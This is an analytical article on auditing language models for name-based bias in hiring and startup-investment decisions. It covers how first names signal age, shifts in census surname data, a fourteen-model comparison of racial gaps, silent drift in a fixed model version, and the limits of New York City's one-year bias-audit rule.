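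The distinctively Black first names on the list also often suggest that an applicant was born after about 1970. In *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, Fryer and Levitt (2004) found from California birth records that Black and White parents chose fairly similar first names in the 1960s. Over a few years in the early 1970s, most Black parents, particularly in segregated neighborhoods, turned to increasingly distinctive names, while some moved closer to White parents' choices. Fryer and Levitt think the Black Power movement best explains the change. An auditor who invents a 65-year-old Black applicant therefore has fewer distinctively Black names to choose from.

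The Black and White names have not aged equally, so a comparison between them may be unfair. Emily became the most popular name for American baby girls in the late 1990s and early 2000s, while far fewer parents chose Lakisha after the 1980s. An Emily could easily be 25, but a Lakisha is more likely to be in her forties. Suppose a model advances applicants 0.1 percentage points less often for each extra year of age it infers, and it infers that Lakisha is 15 years older than Emily. The audit will show a gap of 1.5 percentage points even if the model does not use race.

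In Bone and colleagues' audit, the penalty for older applicants was larger than the effect of race, although the résumés signaled age with a graduation date. Such a date may also stop a model from guessing age from the name, but nobody seems to have tested this with the names from the 1970s.

It is safer to choose names that were common in the year the invented applicant was born, as Leininger and colleagues did for their German résumés. For American names, voter files that record both race and age are a better source than the census file, which combines all ages.

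### What changed in the surname table

Surnames keep their associations much longer. ABC7 New York's *The 'blackest name' in America?* (2011) reports that some historians think many Black Americans chose the name Washington after the Civil War to assert their freedom, and most people with the name today are Black. The fifteen most common American surnames were the same in 2020 as in 2010, except that Rodriguez overtook Davis for eighth place. Joshua Comenetz, the head of the names project, predicts in the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026) that Smith will still be first in 2075.

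The group shares have changed more than the rankings. The figures for the surname Washington come from HowManyOfMe's *How Common Is the Last Name Washington?*, a web page that republishes the census tables.

| People named Washington | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89.9% | 87.5% | 83.6% |
| Two or more races | 2.6% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| White | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Hispanic | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
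| Rank among all surnames | 138 | 145 | 148 |

The Black share fell by about 4 points between 2010 and 2020. More than half of that drop matches the rise in people who reported two or more races, some of whom probably described the same ancestry differently in 2020. The NYC Population Division's *New York City’s Burgeoning Multiracial Population* links the decline in the city's single-race Black and White counts partly to the new questionnaire and partly to changes in how people identify themselves. Under one of the questionnaire changes, described in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Improvements to the 2020 Census Race and Hispanic Origin Question Designs* (2021), people who ticked "Some Other Race" had to print their "race or origin" instead of just their "race". The bureau also revised its method for compiling the surname table, according to its *Last Name Data From the 2020 Census* (2026).

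An auditor with a fixed cut-off may have to reclassify a surname when a new table comes out. With a cut-off of 0.85, Washington qualifies under the 2010 table but not the 2020 one. Lowering the cut-off slightly makes more sense than dropping the name, since most people who had it in 2020 also had it in 2010, and a recruiter reading résumés has no reason to think of the name differently.

Jefferson, the other surname that Darolia and colleagues gave their Black applicants, ranked 615th in both years. In 2020, 71.6% of its bearers were Black, according to NameCensus' *Jefferson*, compared with about 75% in older figures. Garcia ranked sixth in both years, and the Hispanic share of its bearers barely changed, from about 92% to 91%.

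Asian surnames are changing faster because of immigration. All but one of the fastest-growing surnames among the top 1,000 between 2010 and 2020 were predominantly Asian, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). The number of people named Zhang rose by 74%, from about 70,000 to 122,000, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Over 96% of them are Asian, so Zhang passes any cut-off. But if many of the new Zhangs are recent immigrants, the name may suggest an immigrant more strongly than it did in 2010, which the group share doesn't measure.

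### Fourteen models and one list of names

The best evidence that the models' behavior has changed comes from Gao and colleagues, because all fourteen of their models judged the same applicants under the same names. The researchers took 6,006 entry-level postings from large American companies and made four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The prompt described the job only by employer, title, location and date. The names came from Bertrand and Mullainathan's list and from Kline, Rose and Walters's list, which includes the Amish surnames.

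The table shows how often each model advanced only one applicant in a pair. A positive gap favors White names.

| Model | Year | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Gap, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
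| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 |
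| Qwen 3.5 397B | 2026 | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 |

(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, which is a year too early.)

Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores every pair in which both applicants got the same answer. If b pairs favored the White name and c pairs favored the Black one, the test statistic is:

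(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

If the name made no difference, b and c would be about equal, and the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The result is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186, for GPT-3.5 and 0.6 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Because the four pairs for each posting aren't fully independent, the researchers also resampled whole postings to get the intervals, and this didn't change the main results.

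GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points is larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among 108 large American employers. Because the model advanced 91% of all applicants, the difference is easier to see in the rejections. It rejected applicants with Black names about a quarter more often. All thirteen later models advanced applicants with Black names more often. The difference was statistically significant in nine of them, and in seven after correcting for testing fourteen models.

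Every model was tested with the same names, so the names alone can't explain why GPT-3.5 differs from the later models. But the shared names make the agreement among the thirteen later models less reassuring than it looks, as with Törnberg's 19 models.

The claim that bias reversed between generations also depends on a single model from 2023. Iso and colleagues found racial bias in Llama 1, another early model, but not in its successors, which fits the claim. Gaebler and colleagues' audit fits less well, because its models included GPT-3.5 and the ratings favored minority applicants for teaching jobs. So a model's age isn't enough to predict which group it will favor.

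Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected the bias and then moved toward neutrality as their methods improved. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, with a gap that went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. However, the last change is 0.47 points, only slightly larger than the combined margin of error of about 0.43. The panel as a whole doesn't fit the pattern, because GLM-5.1, the newest model, has the second-largest gap in favor of Black names.

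The researchers also compared men's and women's names in thirteen of the models. GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve favored women, by as much as 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues report that the race and gender gaps rise and fall together across models, and they take this as a sign of a common cause. Their figures give a correlation of about 0.3 with GPT-3.5 and about −0.1 without it, so the pattern comes entirely from that model.

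### Did training cause the reversal?

The most likely cause is developers' efforts after 2023 to remove bias, and Bone and colleagues showed that post-training can change a gap by several points. But Gao and colleagues only compared finished models, which also differ in size, training text and developer. Size may matter as much as age. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B within a few months of each other, yet one favored Black names by 3.01 points and the other had a gap close to zero.

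A direct test would run the same pairs on copies of one model saved before and after each stage of training. Only the developer can do this for a closed model like GPT-5.4 Mini, but anyone can do part of it with an open model if its developer also publishes the version from before post-training.

An auditor who updates an old experiment should avoid changing the names and the model at the same time. Running both the old and new lists on the current model shows how changing the names affects the results, and the old list's results can also be compared with earlier ones.

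### A model that kept its name

A model may change after an employer has it audited, even if its name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same experiment in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all. The models played a venture capital investor. They read a startup's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much.

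Each profile included a name, matching pronouns and a university. The 36 names covered six origin groups (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latino, Kurdish and Roma), with three men's and three women's names in each. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or lower-ranked ones in the same countries, such as the University of Utah. Each run used every combination of name and university 25 times, for a total of 5,400 requests.

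Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available to Facchini a year later under the same identifier, which includes a date and is supposed to specify a fixed version. The prompts were exactly the same in both rounds. The table shows GPT-4.1's preference for each origin group relative to White Americans, in standard deviations of the amount invested.

| Founder | Sept. 2025 | Sept. 2026 | Oct. 2026 |
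|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latino name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Facchini tested these seven effects together with two for the university's country and found that the overall pattern had changed significantly over the year (p = 0.005). But no single change, not even the disappearance of the French advantage, was significant once the analysis treated the 36 names as the sample and corrected for nine tests.

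The cause is unknown. OpenAI says in its documentation that it adjusts its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's answers. The company might also have replaced the model, since there is no record of which model produced the 2025 responses. Or the cause could be ordinary variation between runs. GPT-4.1 changed little in the five weeks after September 2026, but the elite-university advantage in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same period. Facchini repeated the test on each model only once, so nobody knows how unusual such a jump is.

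### The university result is stronger than the origin results

In all sixteen runs, across five providers, the models favored founders from elite universities. In October 2026, with six pitches, the advantage was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. Every name appeared with both kinds of university, so a peculiar name can't distort the comparison. The preference may be reasonable, and Facchini doesn't call it unfair.

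The origin results are much weaker. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, generated the names, and Facchini didn't check whether people or models link them to the intended groups. This matters most for the Kurdish and Roma names. A model may read a Kurdish name as Turkish or Iranian, and many Roma have surnames that are common in the country where they live. With six names per group, removing one can reverse the sign of a small effect. The "Roma" advantage of 0.24 has therefore been shown only for the six names tested.

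The comparison over time is somewhat more reliable, because the same names appeared on each date, so any constant effect of a particular name cancels out. But it can't rule out that GPT-4.1's responses changed for only one or two French names rather than for French founders in general.

Facchini concludes that a bias is shared across a class of models and persists as individual models are replaced, and recommends auditing the class. This is convincing for bias related to elite universities. But Gao and colleagues found that the racial gap in GPT-3.5 ran in the opposite direction in most later models, so an audit of several models wouldn't reliably show how the next one will treat Black applicants.

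### Rules that accept an audit for a year

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers there who screen applicants with an automated tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias, and the result is valid for up to a year, according to Facchini. Under the city's 2023 rules, the auditor compares the rates at which the tool selects people of different races and sexes. This measurement differs from that of a name-based audit, but a change of model can make it obsolete just as quickly.

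Google, for example, began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on October 8, 2026. Suppose an employer's tool was built on the older model and was audited on October 1. The audit would still count for almost a year after the tool switched models. Google announced the change in its changelog, which an employer might never read.

Employers can't rely on advance notice either. Facchini found no notice period as long as a year in the documents of five providers and one hosting company. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice before they retire a generally available model, and Anthropic promises 60 days. Google states no minimum for its stable models. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, and Mistral gave the same for its Large model. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same.

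The European Union's AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk and provides for monitoring them once they are in use, so it relies less on a single test. But Facchini finds no notice period in the Act for changes to the underlying model. Companies that build hiring software on someone else's model may have to discover such changes themselves.

A one-year limit is still useful as a maximum. It would work better with a duty to repeat the audit whenever the provider announces a new version, and with a record of which model answered each request. Detecting unannounced changes requires running the same prompts regularly, with a large sample if the bias is small. With Gao and colleagues' sample and GPT-4o mini's margin of error, a change of less than about 0.4 points between two audits could be chance. With a tenth of that sample, a change of less than about 1.2 points could be chance, and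 1.2 points is more than the whole gap in most of their models.

The new audit should also measure more than one outcome. When DeepSeek replaced its V3.1 model, the difference in funding rates between founders from elite and other universities grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Among funded founders, the difference in the amount shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement.

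Lawsuits need evidence about the past. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. If a rejected applicant sues over a decision that a language model made in 2025, an audit of today's version is weak evidence for either side, and the provider may have shut down the 2025 version. An employer that runs an open model on its own computers can keep a copy and test it years later.
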